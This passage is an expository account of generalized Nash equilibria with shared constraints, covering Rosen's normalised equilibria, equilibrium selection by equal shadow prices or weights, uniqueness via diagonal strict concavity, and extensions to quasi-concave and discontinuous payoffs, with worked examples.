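Suppose two firms share two lines, A and B, each with capacity 1. Each firm wants to send 1 unit on each line, and its loss on a line is the square of the amount by which it falls short. A firm's best response is to use all the capacity the other leaves, so every way of dividing the full capacity of the two lines is an equilibrium. If a and b are firm 1's shares of lines A and B, the equilibria form a square, with a and b each ranging from 0 to 1.

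The multipliers for line A are 2(1 − a) for firm 1 and 2a for firm 2. For line B they are 2(1 − b) and 2b. The weights must therefore satisfy both

r_1(1 − a) = r_2a and r_1(1 − b) = r_2b.

The first equation gives a = r_1/(r_1 + r_2), and the second gives the same value for b. The weights therefore produce only the equilibria on the diagonal of the square, where firm 1 has the same share of both lines. No weights give firm 1 three quarters of line A and one quarter of line B, because line A requires weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and line B requires 1 to 3.

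Counting dimensions shows that this is typical. Shikhman cites a theorem showing that, apart from exceptional cases, the equilibria together with their multipliers form a set whose dimension is (n − 1) times the number of shared constraints that hold with equality. The theorem uses a version of the multiplier conditions that also covers infinite multipliers. In the example, the dimension is 1 × 2 = 2. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the weights have n − 1 degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of constraints. For fixed weights, the multiplier condition adds as many equations as the set has dimensions, so one expects isolated points.

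To find the other equilibria, a method needs a separate parameter for each player and constraint. Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima developed two families of variational inequalities of this kind. One family uses prices. Each player pays a surcharge for using each constraint, on top of the common multiplier. In the example, suppose firm 2 pays a surcharge of 1 per unit on line A and firm 1 pays the same on line B. The planner's conditions on line A become

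2(1 − a) = Λ and 2a − 1 = Λ,

which give a = 3/4 and Λ = 1/2. By symmetry, b = 1/4. This is the equilibrium that weights could not reach.

The other family divides the limit into individual quotas, so the players choose from a product set. Giving firm 1 three quarters of line A and one quarter of line B leads to the same equilibrium. Quotas also recover the endpoints that weights miss in the one-constraint example. But quotas can leave part of the limit unused, so the result needs checking against the original game. If player 1's quota is 0.3 and player 2's is 0.7, player 1 chooses 0.3 and player 2 chooses 1/2. Without the quotas, player 1 would move up to 1/2.

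### Who enforces the constraint

The definition of an equilibrium assumes the joint constraint, since it allows only moves that keep the profile in R. The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected that a model of this kind is not really a game, because each player has to know what the others will do before knowing which strategies are available. He called the model a "pseudo-game" and considered it useful only as a tool for proving existence theorems.

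The difficulty appears in the two-player example if the players choose at the same time. Player 1 may expect the equilibrium (1, 0) and choose 1, while player 2 expects (1/2, 1/2) and chooses 1/2. The resulting pair, (1, 1/2), is infeasible, and the model does not specify what happens next. In an ordinary game, players who expect different equilibria may fail to reach one, but their choices are still feasible and have payoffs. Rosen's theorem still holds, but anyone applying it has to explain what keeps the players inside R.

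In some applications, physics or an outside authority enforces the joint constraint. Braouezec and Kiani distinguish external coercion, in which a regulator can punish violations, from internal coercion, in which the players agree to restrain themselves and nobody can fine those who break the agreement. They give international treaties as an example of internal coercion. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, design fairly decentralised algorithms for finding equilibria, but note that the players must still coordinate repeatedly while the algorithms run to respect the constraint.

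A fine can replace the constraint. Suppose the players in the example may choose any numbers between 0 and 1, but each pays F for every unit by which the total exceeds 1. This is an ordinary game on the unit square. The point (α, 1 − α) is an equilibrium of this game if F is at least both multipliers, 2(1 − α) and 2α − 1, because exceeding the limit then costs each player at least as much as they gain from it.

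- If F is 1 or more, all the original equilibria remain.
- If F is 3/4, only those with α between 5/8 and 7/8 remain.
- If F is 1/2, only the variational equilibrium (3/4, 1/4) remains.
- If F is below 1/2, the players exceed the limit.

A heavy fine thus enforces the constraint without selecting an equilibrium, whereas the lowest fine that works selects the variational one.

Another response is to change the solution concept. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2009) argue that the generalised Nash equilibrium may not be appropriate for constraints imposed from outside. They propose the constrained Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game without the shared constraint that also satisfies the constraint. The constraint then needs no enforcement. But often no such equilibrium exists when the constraint has an effect. In the two-player example, the only equilibrium without the constraint is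 (1, 1/2), which is infeasible, so there is no constrained Nash equilibrium.

### How sharing a constraint affects the number of equilibria

*Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) independently proves Braouezec and Kiani's result that sharing individual constraints keeps every old equilibrium and can add new ones.

In one of Braouezec and Kiani's examples, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and each wants their own number to be small. Player 1 must keep x1 + x2 at or below 1, and player 2 must keep it at or above 1/2. With these individual constraints, player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1/2, so (0, 1/2) is the only equilibrium. If both players must respect both limits, every point with x1 + x2 = 1/2 is an equilibrium, because player 1 also can't lower x1 without taking the sum below 1/2.

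Rosen's map with equal weights finds all of these points. Player 1's payoff is −x1 − x2 and player 2's is x1 − x2, so the planner minimises y1 + y2 and is indifferent between all the points where the sum is 1/2. The planner chooses (0, 1/2), the equilibrium that does not depend on an agreement, if player 1 has the larger weight, and (1/2, 0) if player 2 does.

The other example has an equilibrium only when the players share the constraint. Each player chooses a number from [0, 1] and wants it to be as small as possible. If all the others choose at least 0.9, a player may choose any number from 1/2 to 1; otherwise, the player has no permissible choice. A player who can choose therefore prefers 1/2, which leaves everyone else with no permissible choice. If the players must also respect one another's constraints, nobody may go below 0.9, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.9.

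*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) points out that multipliers can show whether an equilibrium depends on the agreement. If every player's multipliers for the other players' constraints can be set to zero, those constraints are not preventing any player from doing better, and the profile is also an equilibrium with individual constraints. In the first example, this is possible at (0, 1/2), where player 1 could not choose a smaller number anyway, but not at (1/4, 1/4), where only player 2's constraint stops player 1 from choosing a smaller number.

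Braouezec and Kiani keep the feasible set fixed and change only who is responsible for staying in it. Adding a new constraint can still remove equilibria. For example, the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1 removes (1, 1/2).

### Is an equal shadow price a reason to select an equilibrium?

A game with a shared constraint often has a continuum of equilibria, so researchers commonly select the variational ones. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) calls the requirement of a common multiplier "a powerful equilibrium selection mechanism". Hall and colleagues list applications where this choice is justified as fair, including autonomous driving, energy trading, supply chains and traffic routing.

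The economic argument for equal multipliers treats the multiplier as a price. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) traces the condition to economic models in which multipliers are equal because they are shadow prices of resources. In the two-player example, suppose each player buys room at a price p per unit. Player 1 buys 1 − p/2 and player 2 buys 1/2 − p/2. Total demand equals the available room at p = 1/2, where the players buy 3/4 and 1/4, which is the variational equilibrium. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* similarly describes the common multiplier as a uniform auction price.

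This supports the variational equilibrium if there is a market in which everyone pays the same price, but the game itself contains no such market. Charging players different prices would lead to other equilibria. For instance, a price of 1/4 for player 1 and 3/4 for player 2 leads to (7/8, 1/8). A regulator has a reason to charge everyone the same price if it cannot tell the players apart, but otherwise it may have reasons to charge different prices.

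A selection rule should also select at least one equilibrium whenever one exists. Kulkarni and Shanbhag, in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, look for conditions under which the variational equilibrium is a refinement in this sense. A variational equilibrium always exists under Rosen's hypotheses, but may not exist without compactness. Suppose two players choose any real numbers with x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and their payoffs are x1 and 2x2. Every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 is an equilibrium, with multipliers 1 and 2. Because the multipliers differ, none of these equilibria is variational, but all of them are normalised with weights (2, 1).

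The rule may also fail to narrow the choice. If the payoffs are x1 and x2 and the players' numbers are non-negative, all the equilibria have equal multipliers and are therefore variational. In Shikhman's version of this example, which also requires x1 ≥ x2, subtracting εx1²/2 and εx2² from the payoffs leaves only (2/3, 1/3), however small the positive number ε is, so the selection depends entirely on tiny terms in the payoffs. *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets* (2020) finds the same problem in a model of buyers who pay for shared data. The buyers' costs are linear in certain payments, so if one equilibrium is variational, all others that differ from it only in those payments are too.

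Hall and colleagues object more fundamentally that equal multipliers depend on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying player 1's payoff by 3 changes neither player 1's preferences nor the equilibria. But it moves the variational equilibrium from (3/4, 1/4) to (7/8, 1/8), since it has the same effect as weights (3, 1). Saying that the players face an equal shadow price therefore assumes that a unit of payoff for one is worth as much as a unit for the other. Hall and colleagues prove that multiplying all costs by the same positive number, or adding constants, leaves the set of variational equilibria unchanged, but multiplying each cost by a different number can change it. They conclude that a planner who appeals to fairness has to collect comparable information about the players' costs in a way that the players cannot manipulate. In the example, player 1 would benefit from exaggerating the size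 of their payoff.

Even with comparable units, equal shadow prices need not give players similar payoffs. In the game with 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1 in which both players want 2, the multipliers at (0, 1) are both 2, but the payoffs are −4 and −1. At the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3), both payoffs are −25/9. Hall and colleagues show that if each player's payoff depends only on that player's own strategy, as it does here, the variational equilibrium maximises the total payoff. That equilibrium is (0, 1), where the total is −5, compared with −50/9 at (1/3, 1/3), so equal shadow prices select the more efficient but less equal outcome. Hall and colleagues propose choosing a measure of fairness first and then selecting the equilibrium that scores best on it. Maximising the lower of the two payoffs, for example, selects (1/3, 1/3).

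In Krawczyk's work on pollution games, a regulator chooses the weights, which determine how much of the burden of meeting the joint limit falls on each polluter, and uses the resulting multipliers as charges to make the polluters comply. In the two-player example, a regulator who wants (7/8, 1/8) can choose weights (3, 1) and charge player 1 at a rate of 1/4 and player 2 at 3/4 for exceeding the limit. Bongarti and Hintermüller similarly describe the weights as a "multiplier bias" that selects one equilibrium among many. On this view, equal weights are a policy choice that the regulator has to justify like any other.

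## When the normalised equilibrium is unique

A regulator who uses weights to select an equilibrium needs there to be only one equilibrium for those weights. Kakutani's theorem shows that Γ_r has at least one fixed point but does not rule out others. Rosen's uniqueness theorem shows that there is only one if the slopes of the payoffs satisfy a certain condition, so the payoffs must be differentiable in each player's own strategy.

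### Fixed points as solutions of a variational inequality

Let ρ_r(x,y) be the payoff sum with positive weights r, which Γ_r maximises over y in R. Its gradient with respect to y at the point y = x is the weighted pseudogradient

g(x,r) = (r_1∇_1u_1(x), ..., r_n∇_nu_n(x)).

**Claim.** Under Rosen's hypotheses, a point x of R is a fixed point of Γ_r exactly when g(x,r)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in R.

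Suppose first that x is a fixed point, and take any y in R. Since R is convex, x + t(y − x) is in R for every t between 0 and 1. Moving from x to any of these points cannot raise the sum, so the sum's slope at x in the direction y − x, which is g(x,r)·(y − x), is at most zero.

Now suppose that the inequality holds. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

ρ_r(x,y) ≤ ρ_r(x,x) + g(x,r)·(y − x) ≤ ρ_r(x,x)

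for every y in R, and x is a fixed point.

In the duopoly with profits q_i(1 − q1 − q2) and the cap q1 + q2 ≤ 1/2, equal weights give g = (1/4, 1/4) at x = (1/4, 1/4). Then g·(y − x) = (y1 + y2 − 1/2)/4, which is never positive for y in R, so (1/4, 1/4) is a fixed point for equal weights. At x = (3/8, 1/8), g is (1/8, 3/8), and y = (1/4, 1/4) gives g·(y − x) = 1/32. This is positive, so (3/8, 1/8) is not a fixed point for equal weights.

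### Two single-valued maps with the same fixed points

Γ_r can assign many points to one profile. Two other maps assign exactly one and have the same fixed points.

The first uses projection. For any point z, let proj(z) be the point of R closest to z. A point p of R is the closest one exactly when (z − p)·(y − p) ≤ 0 for every y in R, because otherwise a small step from p towards some y would bring it closer to z. For any τ > 0, consider the map that sends x to

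proj(x + τg(x,r)).

This map moves x by τg(x,r), along the players' slopes, and then takes the nearest feasible profile. If we set z = x + τg(x,r) and p = x in the test for the closest point, x is a fixed point exactly when τg(x,r)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in R. Dividing by τ gives the variational inequality, so the fixed points are the normalised equilibria for r, whatever the value of τ.

In the capped duopoly with equal weights, g at (1/2, 0) is (0, 1/2). Starting from (1/2, 0) with τ = 1/2, the map moves to (1/2, 1/4), which exceeds the cap, and then projects to (3/8, 1/8). With τ = 1, it reaches (1/4, 1/4) in one step. With τ = 2, it alternates between (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), although its only fixed point is still (1/4, 1/4).

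Projection never increases the distance between two points, so the map is continuous if g is. Brouwer's theorem then gives another proof of existence. This proof uses slopes only at points of R, so it does not need payoffs far outside R. In the shared-server example, it works without replacing the delay by a tangent line beyond the limit. It does not apply to the earlier game with no equilibrium, because player 1's slope in that game jumps from −1/3 to 1 when player 2's point reaches (0, 0).

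If the payoffs have continuous slopes and R has an interior, the payoffs inside R also determine which equilibria are normalised, because they determine the slopes everywhere on R, including its boundary. In the two-player example on the triangle, changing player 1's payoff outside R enlarged the set of fixed points, but the new payoff had a kink at the edge of R.

The other map keeps the payoff sum and subtracts a penalty for moving. For a number c > 0, let y_c(x) be the point y of R that maximises

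ρ_r(x,y) − (c/2)|x − y|².

The penalty makes this expression strictly concave in y, meaning that its graph lies strictly above the segment between any two of its points, so it has only one maximiser. Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2006) prove in *Optimization Reformulations of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem Using Nikaido-Isoda-Type Functions* that, for equal weights, the fixed points of y_c are the normalised equilibria. Their argument works for any positive weights.

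If x is a fixed point of Γ_r, no y in R has a larger payoff sum than x. Subtracting a penalty from the sum at y cannot change that, so y_c(x) = x.

Conversely, suppose that y_c(x) = x but some y in R raises the payoff sum by d > 0. By concavity, moving a fraction t of the way from x to y raises the sum by at least td, while the penalty is (c/2)t²|x − y|². For small t > 0 the gain exceeds the penalty, which contradicts the assumption that x is the maximiser.

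von Heusinger, Kanzow and Fukushima (2009), in *Newton's Method for Computing a Normalized Equilibrium in the Generalized Nash Game*, reach the same conclusion by comparing the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the two maximisation problems. That route requires a regularity condition on the constraints. The argument with a partial move needs neither multipliers nor differentiable payoffs.

The map y_c is continuous on a compact R, because it has a closed graph for the same reason as Γ_r and takes only one value at each point. In the capped duopoly with equal weights, Γ sends (1/2, 0) to (3/8, 1/8), while y_c with c = 1 sends it only as far as (5/12, 1/12).

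If we replace the payoff sum with its linear approximation at x, the regularised problem is to maximise g(x,r)·(y − x) − (c/2)|x − y|² over y. Completing the square shows that the solution is the projection with τ = 1/c. The projection and the regularised map are therefore the same when each player's payoff is linear in that player's own strategy.

von Heusinger and Kanzow also let y range over P(x), the product of the sections at x, instead of R. The fixed points are then all the equilibria, but the sections can again change abruptly. In the disc example with u_1 = z, suppose that player 1 is at height 0 and player 2's point moves along the rim towards (1, 0). Player 1's regularised best response is 0 all the way and then jumps to 1 or 1/c, whichever is smaller.

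A single-valued map can have many fixed points. For example, if two players choose non-negative numbers x1 and x2 with x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and their payoffs are x1 and x2, then both maps fix every point on the edge x1 + x2 = 1 when the weights are equal. Uniqueness therefore requires a condition on the payoffs.

### Rosen's condition

The payoffs are diagonally strictly concave on R for the weights r if

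(g(y,r) − g(x,r))·(y − x) < 0

for every two different points x and y of R. With one player, this means that the slope falls in the direction of any move, which is the same as strict concavity of the payoff. With several players, it requires the weighted slopes to fall on balance when everyone moves from x to y, including the effect of each player's move on the others' slopes.

**Rosen's uniqueness theorem.** If the payoffs are diagonally strictly concave on R for the weights r, the game has at most one normalised equilibrium for r.

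To prove this, suppose that x and y are two of them. The variational inequality at x, applied to the point y, and the inequality at y, applied to the point x, give

g(x,r)·(y − x) ≤ 0 and g(y,r)·(x − y) ≤ 0.

Adding them gives (g(y,r) − g(x,r))·(y − x) ≥ 0, which contradicts the condition.

The proof does not use compactness. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, point out that uniqueness on a product set therefore holds even when the set is unbounded, provided an equilibrium exists. If a single player chooses any real number x and receives −e^(−x), for example, the game satisfies the condition but has no equilibrium, because a larger x always gives a higher payoff. When R is compact, Rosen's existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium for r, so there is exactly one.

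Strict concavity in each player's own strategy does not guarantee uniqueness. The game on the unit square with u_1 = −x1² + 2x1x2 and u_2 = −x2² + 3x1x2 satisfies this requirement but has equilibria at (0, 0) and (1, 1). It fails Rosen's condition because g is zero at (0, 0) and (0, r_2) at (1, 1), so the product in the condition is r_2, which is positive for all weights.

### The matrix test

Checking every pair of points is difficult, so Rosen also gave a test that uses one point at a time. If the slopes are continuously differentiable, let G(x,r) be the Jacobian of g(x,r), the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the entries of x. The payoffs are diagonally strictly concave if the symmetric matrix G + Gᵀ is negative definite at every x in R, meaning that v·(G + Gᵀ)v < 0 for every non-zero vector v.

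To see why, let v = y − x. Along the segment from x to y, g·v changes at the rate v·Gv, which is half of v·(G + Gᵀ)v and therefore negative. So g·v is smaller at y than at x, as Rosen's condition requires.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. A single player with payoff −x⁴ satisfies Rosen's condition, but the test fails because the second derivative is zero at x = 0.

For two players who each choose one number, the test requires both payoffs to have negative second derivatives in the player's own number and

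4r_1r_2 · (∂²u_1/∂x1²) · (∂²u_2/∂x2²) > (r_1 · ∂²u_1/∂x1∂x2 + r_2 · ∂²u_2/∂x1∂x2)².

The left side measures how quickly each player's slope falls as their own choice increases, and the right side measures how strongly the players affect each other's slopes. If these cross effects have opposite signs, suitable weights can make them cancel. For example, let u_1 = −x1² + 10x1x2 and u_2 = −x2² − 10x1x2. With equal weights the right side is 0 and the left side is 16, so the test holds. The test fails if r_1/r_2 is below about 0.67 or above about 1.49.

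*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) compares Rosen's test with a uniqueness condition for two-player games that are zero-sum apart from terms in each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. When each player chooses one number, this condition requires only that each player's payoff have a negative second derivative in that player's own number. Rosen's test generally limits the cross effects too, but in these games they are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel and the test reduces to the same condition.

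### What the theorem gives on product and coupled sets

On a product set, every equilibrium is a fixed point of Γ_r for all positive weights, so the game has at most one equilibrium if Rosen's condition holds for even one choice of weights. The weights are used only in the proof.

On a coupled set, the theorem establishes uniqueness only for the normalised equilibrium with the given weights. Rosen's abstract refers to "a unique equilibrium point for every strictly concave game", which is too strong for a coupled set unless "equilibrium point" means a normalised one. The proof does not cover other equilibria because they need not satisfy the variational inequality over R.

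Without the cap, the duopoly's only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3). With the cap, every point of the segment q1 + q2 = 1/2 is an equilibrium, even though the payoffs are unchanged and are diagonally strictly concave with equal weights in both games. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives another two-player game in which adding a shared constraint turns a unique equilibrium into a continuum.

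Both x = (1/2, 0) and y = (1/4, 1/4) are equilibria. At x, firm 2 would earn more by producing more, so its slope is positive, and y_2 is larger than x_2. The point x is still an equilibrium because the cap leaves firm 2 no room to move. On a product set it would not be, since firm 2 could earn more by moving slightly towards y_2.

To find the normalised equilibria, note that at a point of the segment the firms' slopes are

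1 − 2q1 − q2 = q2 and 1 − q1 − 2q2 = q1.

Each firm's slope, and so its multiplier for the cap, equals the other firm's output. The variational inequality requires r_1q2 = r_2q1, which means that the firms divide the cap in proportion to their weights:

(q1, q2) = (r_1, r_2) / (2(r_1 + r_2)).

No other point qualifies. Below the cap both slopes are positive, so increasing both outputs would violate the inequality. At either end of the segment, the idle firm has a positive slope and the other firm has a slope of zero, so shifting output to the idle firm would violate the inequality.

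The Jacobian of g has rows (−2r_1, −r_1) and (−r_2, −2r_2). The matrix test therefore requires 16r_1r_2 > (r_1 + r_2)². With k = r_1/r_2, this becomes k² − 14k + 1 < 0, which holds for k between 7 − √48 and 7 + √48, or about 0.07 and 13.9.

| Weights | Normalised equilibrium | 16r_1r_2 − (r_1 + r_2)² | Matrix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1/4, 1/4) | 12 | Holds |
| (3, 1) | (3/8, 1/8) | 32 | Holds |
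| (13, 1) | (13/28, 1/28) | 12 | Holds |
| (20, 1) | (10/21, 1/42) | −121 | Fails |

With weights (20, 1), the normalised equilibrium is still unique, although the test fails. Rosen's condition fails too, because the slopes rise on balance when firm 1 adds one unit of output for every five that firm 2 cuts. But all the normalised equilibria lie on the segment, along which one firm's output rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. In that direction, v = (1, −1) and v·Gv = −(r_1 + r_2), which is negative for all positive weights.

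### Weights with several normalised equilibria

von Heusinger and colleagues warn that a normalised equilibrium may be unique for some weights and not for others. An example from Shikhman shows how this can happen. Written with payoffs instead of costs, it has

u_1 = x1(1 − x2) and u_2 = x2(1 − x1/2),

with x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0 as shared constraints. The equilibria are the points (1 − t, t) with t between 0 and 1/2. Each payoff is linear in the player's own number, so the matrix test fails for all weights.

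At (1 − t, t), the weighted slopes are r_1(1 − t) and r_2(1 + t)/2. A point strictly between the endpoints is normalised only if these are equal. At (1, 0), the constraint x2 ≥ 0 prevents any further shift towards player 1, so player 1's weighted slope only has to be at least as large as player 2's. At (1/2, 1/2), where x1 ≥ x2 prevents a further shift towards player 2, it has to be at most as large. The result depends on k = r_1/r_2:

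- If k is below 1/2, only (1/2, 1/2) is normalised.
- If k is between 1/2 and 3/2, both endpoints are normalised, and so is the point with t = (2k − 1)/(2k + 1).
- If k is above 3/2, only (1, 0) is normalised.

With equal weights, the planner's problem therefore has three fixed points: (1, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2). At k = 1/2 and k = 3/2, both endpoints are normalised. Shikhman lists only one in each case, but the other also satisfies the definition, with a multiplier of zero.

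### Local uniqueness

Even when a game has several normalised equilibria for the same weights, each may be isolated from the rest. Shikhman proves that this is so for any normalised equilibrium that meets three requirements:

- The gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent.
- The planner's multipliers for all binding constraints are positive.
- The Jacobian of g, adjusted for the curvature of the binding constraints, is non-singular when restricted to the directions that keep those constraints binding.

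Suppose a sequence of normalised equilibria approaches the given one. By linear independence, their multipliers converge to those of the given equilibrium. They therefore eventually become positive too, so the same constraints must bind. The equilibrium conditions then form a system with as many equations as unknowns. The third requirement makes the system's Jacobian non-singular, so by the inverse function theorem there is no other solution nearby.

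The third requirement is weaker than the matrix test because it concerns only some directions and allows the slopes to rise in them, as long as the restricted Jacobian is non-singular. In Shikhman's example, (2/3, 1/3) satisfies it with equal weights because v·Gv is 3/2 for v = (1, −1). The slopes rise along the edge, so there can be several normalised equilibria, but this one is still isolated from the others. The capped duopoly satisfies all three requirements for all positive weights.

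Shikhman also proves that, for any fixed weights, the requirements hold at all normalised equilibria in typical games, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs and constraints is enough to make them hold. If R is compact and Rosen's other hypotheses hold, such a game has only finitely many normalised equilibria for those weights, because infinitely many would accumulate at a point of R that is itself a normalised equilibrium, contradicting local uniqueness. The local uniqueness results do not require concave payoffs or a convex R, but without these a solution of the first-order conditions need not be an equilibrium.

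### Comparing shares instead of strategies

A game on a product set can have a unique equilibrium and still fail Rosen's condition. Altman and colleagues study the sale of a divisible good, such as bandwidth, under what they call the Kelly mechanism. Player i bids b_i ≥ 0, pays the bid and receives the share β_i = b_i/(b_1 + ... + b_n). The payoff is U_i(β_i) − b_i, where U_i is concave, increasing and continuously differentiable. Earlier work had shown that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

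Altman and colleagues prove that with two players and U_i(β) = β, the matrix test fails for all weights. They leave open whether Rosen's condition also fails. If zero bids are allowed, comparing (1, 0) with (2, 0) shows that it does. Player 1 already receives the whole good at (1, 0), so a higher bid only raises the payment, and player 1's slope is −1 at both profiles. Player 2's bid is the same at both, so the product is zero, but Rosen's condition requires it to be negative. If all bids must be positive, however, Rosen's condition holds with equal weights, because G + Gᵀ has negative diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere.

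Their generalisation rescales the strategies before comparing them. When each player chooses one non-negative number, it requires a non-negative function T, positive at every equilibrium, such that the sum over players of

r_i · (b′_i/T(b′) − b_i/T(b)) · (T(b′)∂_iu_i(b′) − T(b)∂_iu_i(b))

is negative for any two profiles b and b′ whose rescaled versions b/T(b) and b′/T(b′) differ. Here ∂_iu_i is the slope of player i's payoff in the player's own number. Setting T = 1 everywhere recovers Rosen's condition.

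Under this condition, all equilibria have the same rescaled profile. Suppose two equilibria b and b′ had different ones. Player i's slope at b is zero if b_i is positive and at most zero if b_i is 0, so its product with b′_i/T(b′) − b_i/T(b) is never positive. The same holds with b and b′ exchanged, and adding the inequalities gives a contradiction, as in Rosen's proof. The argument relies on each player being free to choose any non-negative number, so it does not carry over directly to a coupled set.

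In the bidding game, T is the total of the bids, so the rescaled strategies are the shares. Player i's slope multiplied by T is

U_i′(β_i)(1 − β_i) − T.

With equal weights, the T terms cancel from the sum because the shares always add up to 1. The rest of the sum is negative because U_i′(β_i)(1 − β_i) falls as β_i rises. The equilibrium shares are therefore unique, and the first-order condition of any player with a positive bid determines T. With two players and U_i(β) = β, the condition is 1 − β_i = T, so each player receives half the good and bids 1/4.

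Altman and colleagues derive existence from Rosen's theorem, but the shares are discontinuous where every bid is zero, so this step needs an additional argument. The uniqueness proof does not depend on it.

They also connect the bidding game to a game with a coupled set. Suppose that player i pays b_i/r_i instead of b_i, so that a larger r_i means a discount. If all bids are positive at the equilibrium, the resulting shares satisfy

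r_i(1 − β_i)U_i′(β_i) = T for every player i.

This is the multiplier condition for a normalised equilibrium with weights r in another game. In that game, the players choose their shares directly, the shares must add up to 1, and player i's payoff has slope (1 − β_i)U_i′(β_i). A seller can therefore implement that normalised equilibrium through bids and discounts, without imposing a shared limit on the bids. If there are two players and U_i(β) = β, their shares are proportional to r_1 and r_2, just as the duopolists' shares of their cap are.

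### Strategies that are functions

Sometimes a strategy is a function, such as the rate at which a company feeds gas into a network over time. In December 2025, Bongarti and Hintermüller extended Rosen's uniqueness result to Banach spaces, a class of vector spaces that includes many function spaces. The pseudogradient then maps each direction to the players' weighted rates of change in that direction. Rosen's condition keeps the same form, and for sufficiently smooth payoffs, a condition on a linear operator replaces the matrix test.

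Bongarti and Hintermüller give the proof for product sets and refer to Rosen for coupled ones. Adding the two variational inequalities proves both cases, since the calculation does not depend on the dimension of the space.

They add that any numerical method for computing variational equilibria will then converge to the same one. This is true only of methods that converge. Repeating the projection with τ = 2 in the capped duopoly does not converge, even though Rosen's condition holds there for equal weights.

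## What survives when the assumptions are weakened

Rosen's theorem assumes concave, continuous payoffs and a compact, convex joint feasible set in finite-dimensional space. Later authors weakened each of these hypotheses. In some proofs they still look for a fixed point of Γ, but in others they have to replace Γ.

### Quasi-concave payoffs

If the payoffs are only quasi-concave, Γ(x) need not be convex. With payoffs x1³ and x2³ on the triangle x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1, Γ(x) consists of the two points (1, 0) and (0, 1) for every x, as in the earlier example with squares.

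Both points happen to be fixed points of Γ, but a small change to the payoffs removes them. Let

u_1 = (1 + x2)x1³ and u_2 = (1 + x1)x2³.

The planner now maximises (1 + x2)y1³ + (1 + x1)y2³. This is largest at (1, 0) if x2 > x1 and at (0, 1) if x1 > x2. Γ therefore maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), and has no fixed point. But every point on the edge x1 + x2 = 1 is still an equilibrium, because each player always wants a larger number.

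Equilibria depend only on how each player ranks their own strategies, whereas Γ also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Here we could replace the payoffs with x1 and x2, which give the same rankings and are concave. That is not always possible, because a concave function that is constant on an open region has its maximum there. No concave payoff gives the same ranking as a payoff that is constant on such a region but higher elsewhere. Calderón and Cotrina give an example in which a player chooses a point (a, b) and loses |a| + |b|, up to a maximum loss of 1.

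The variational inequality g(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 can have solutions that are not equilibria. With payoffs x1³ and x2³, both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so this point solves the inequality even though both players could gain by moving. Facchinei and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring payoffs to be differentiable and to have a positive slope towards any better strategy. Aussel and Dutta dropped differentiability but still excluded flat regions below the maximum. *A note on coupled constraint Nash games* removed that restriction too and proved that quasi-concavity is enough.

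**Existence with quasi-concave payoffs.** Let R be non-empty, compact and convex. If every payoff is continuous and is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, the game has an equilibrium.

The proof replaces each player's slope with a direction of length 1. Call a strategy z_i better if player i strictly prefers it to x_i while the others play x_-i, whether or not z_i is feasible. By quasi-concavity, the better strategies form a convex set, and x_i is not in it. A hyperplane through x_i therefore has all of them on one side, which means that some unit vector d_i satisfies

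d_i·(z_i − x_i) ≥ 0 for every better z_i.

Let D_i(x) be the set of all weighted averages of such unit vectors. If no strategy is better than x_i, every unit vector qualifies and D_i(x) is the whole unit ball. The task is to find a profile x in R and a vector d = (d_1, ..., d_n), with each d_i in D_i(x), such that

d·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in R.

1. **A solution exists.** Each D_i(x) is non-empty, compact and convex. D_i has a closed graph, because a strategy that is better at x is also better at all profiles close enough to x. Now consider the correspondence that sends a pair (x, d) to all pairs (y, e) in which y maximises d·y over R and each e_i is in D_i(x). Kakutani's theorem gives it a fixed point (x, d). There, x itself maximises d·y over R, as the inequality requires.

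2. **A solution is an equilibrium.** Suppose player i has a better strategy z_i in their section. The profile (z_i, x_-i) is in R, so d_i·(z_i − x_i) ≤ 0. But the better strategies form an open set, since the payoffs are continuous. The inequality that defines the unit vectors is therefore strict, and so it is for their average d_i. This is a contradiction.

With payoffs x1³ and x2³, both directions are 1 everywhere, so the solutions are the points that maximise y1 + y2, which make up the whole edge. The method also finds every equilibrium in the two-player example with targets 1 and 1/2, whereas Γ gives only (3/4, 1/4).

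The selection can still miss some equilibria. In the game with 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1 in which both players want to play 2, the directions are again 1 and 1, but the only solution is (0, 1), where y1 + y2 is largest. If we measure player 1's strategy in units half as large, the constraint becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and every equilibrium is a solution. The selection therefore still depends on the units of the strategies, though no longer on those of the payoffs.

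### Discontinuous payoffs

The same observation about rankings means that some payoffs can be discontinuous. A payoff f is pseudo-continuous if, whenever f(x) < f(y), we have f(x′) < f(y) for every profile x′ close enough to x, and f(y′) > f(x) for every profile y′ close enough to y.

Suppose the manager of each firm in the duopoly receives the firm's profit plus a bonus of 1 if the profit is at least 1/10. The manager's pay jumps where the profit is 1/10, but it is pseudo-continuous because more profit always means more pay. The earlier payoff, which equals x for x < 1 and 0 at x = 1, is not pseudo-continuous, because its value at 1 is lower than its value at 1/2, while its values just below 1 are higher.

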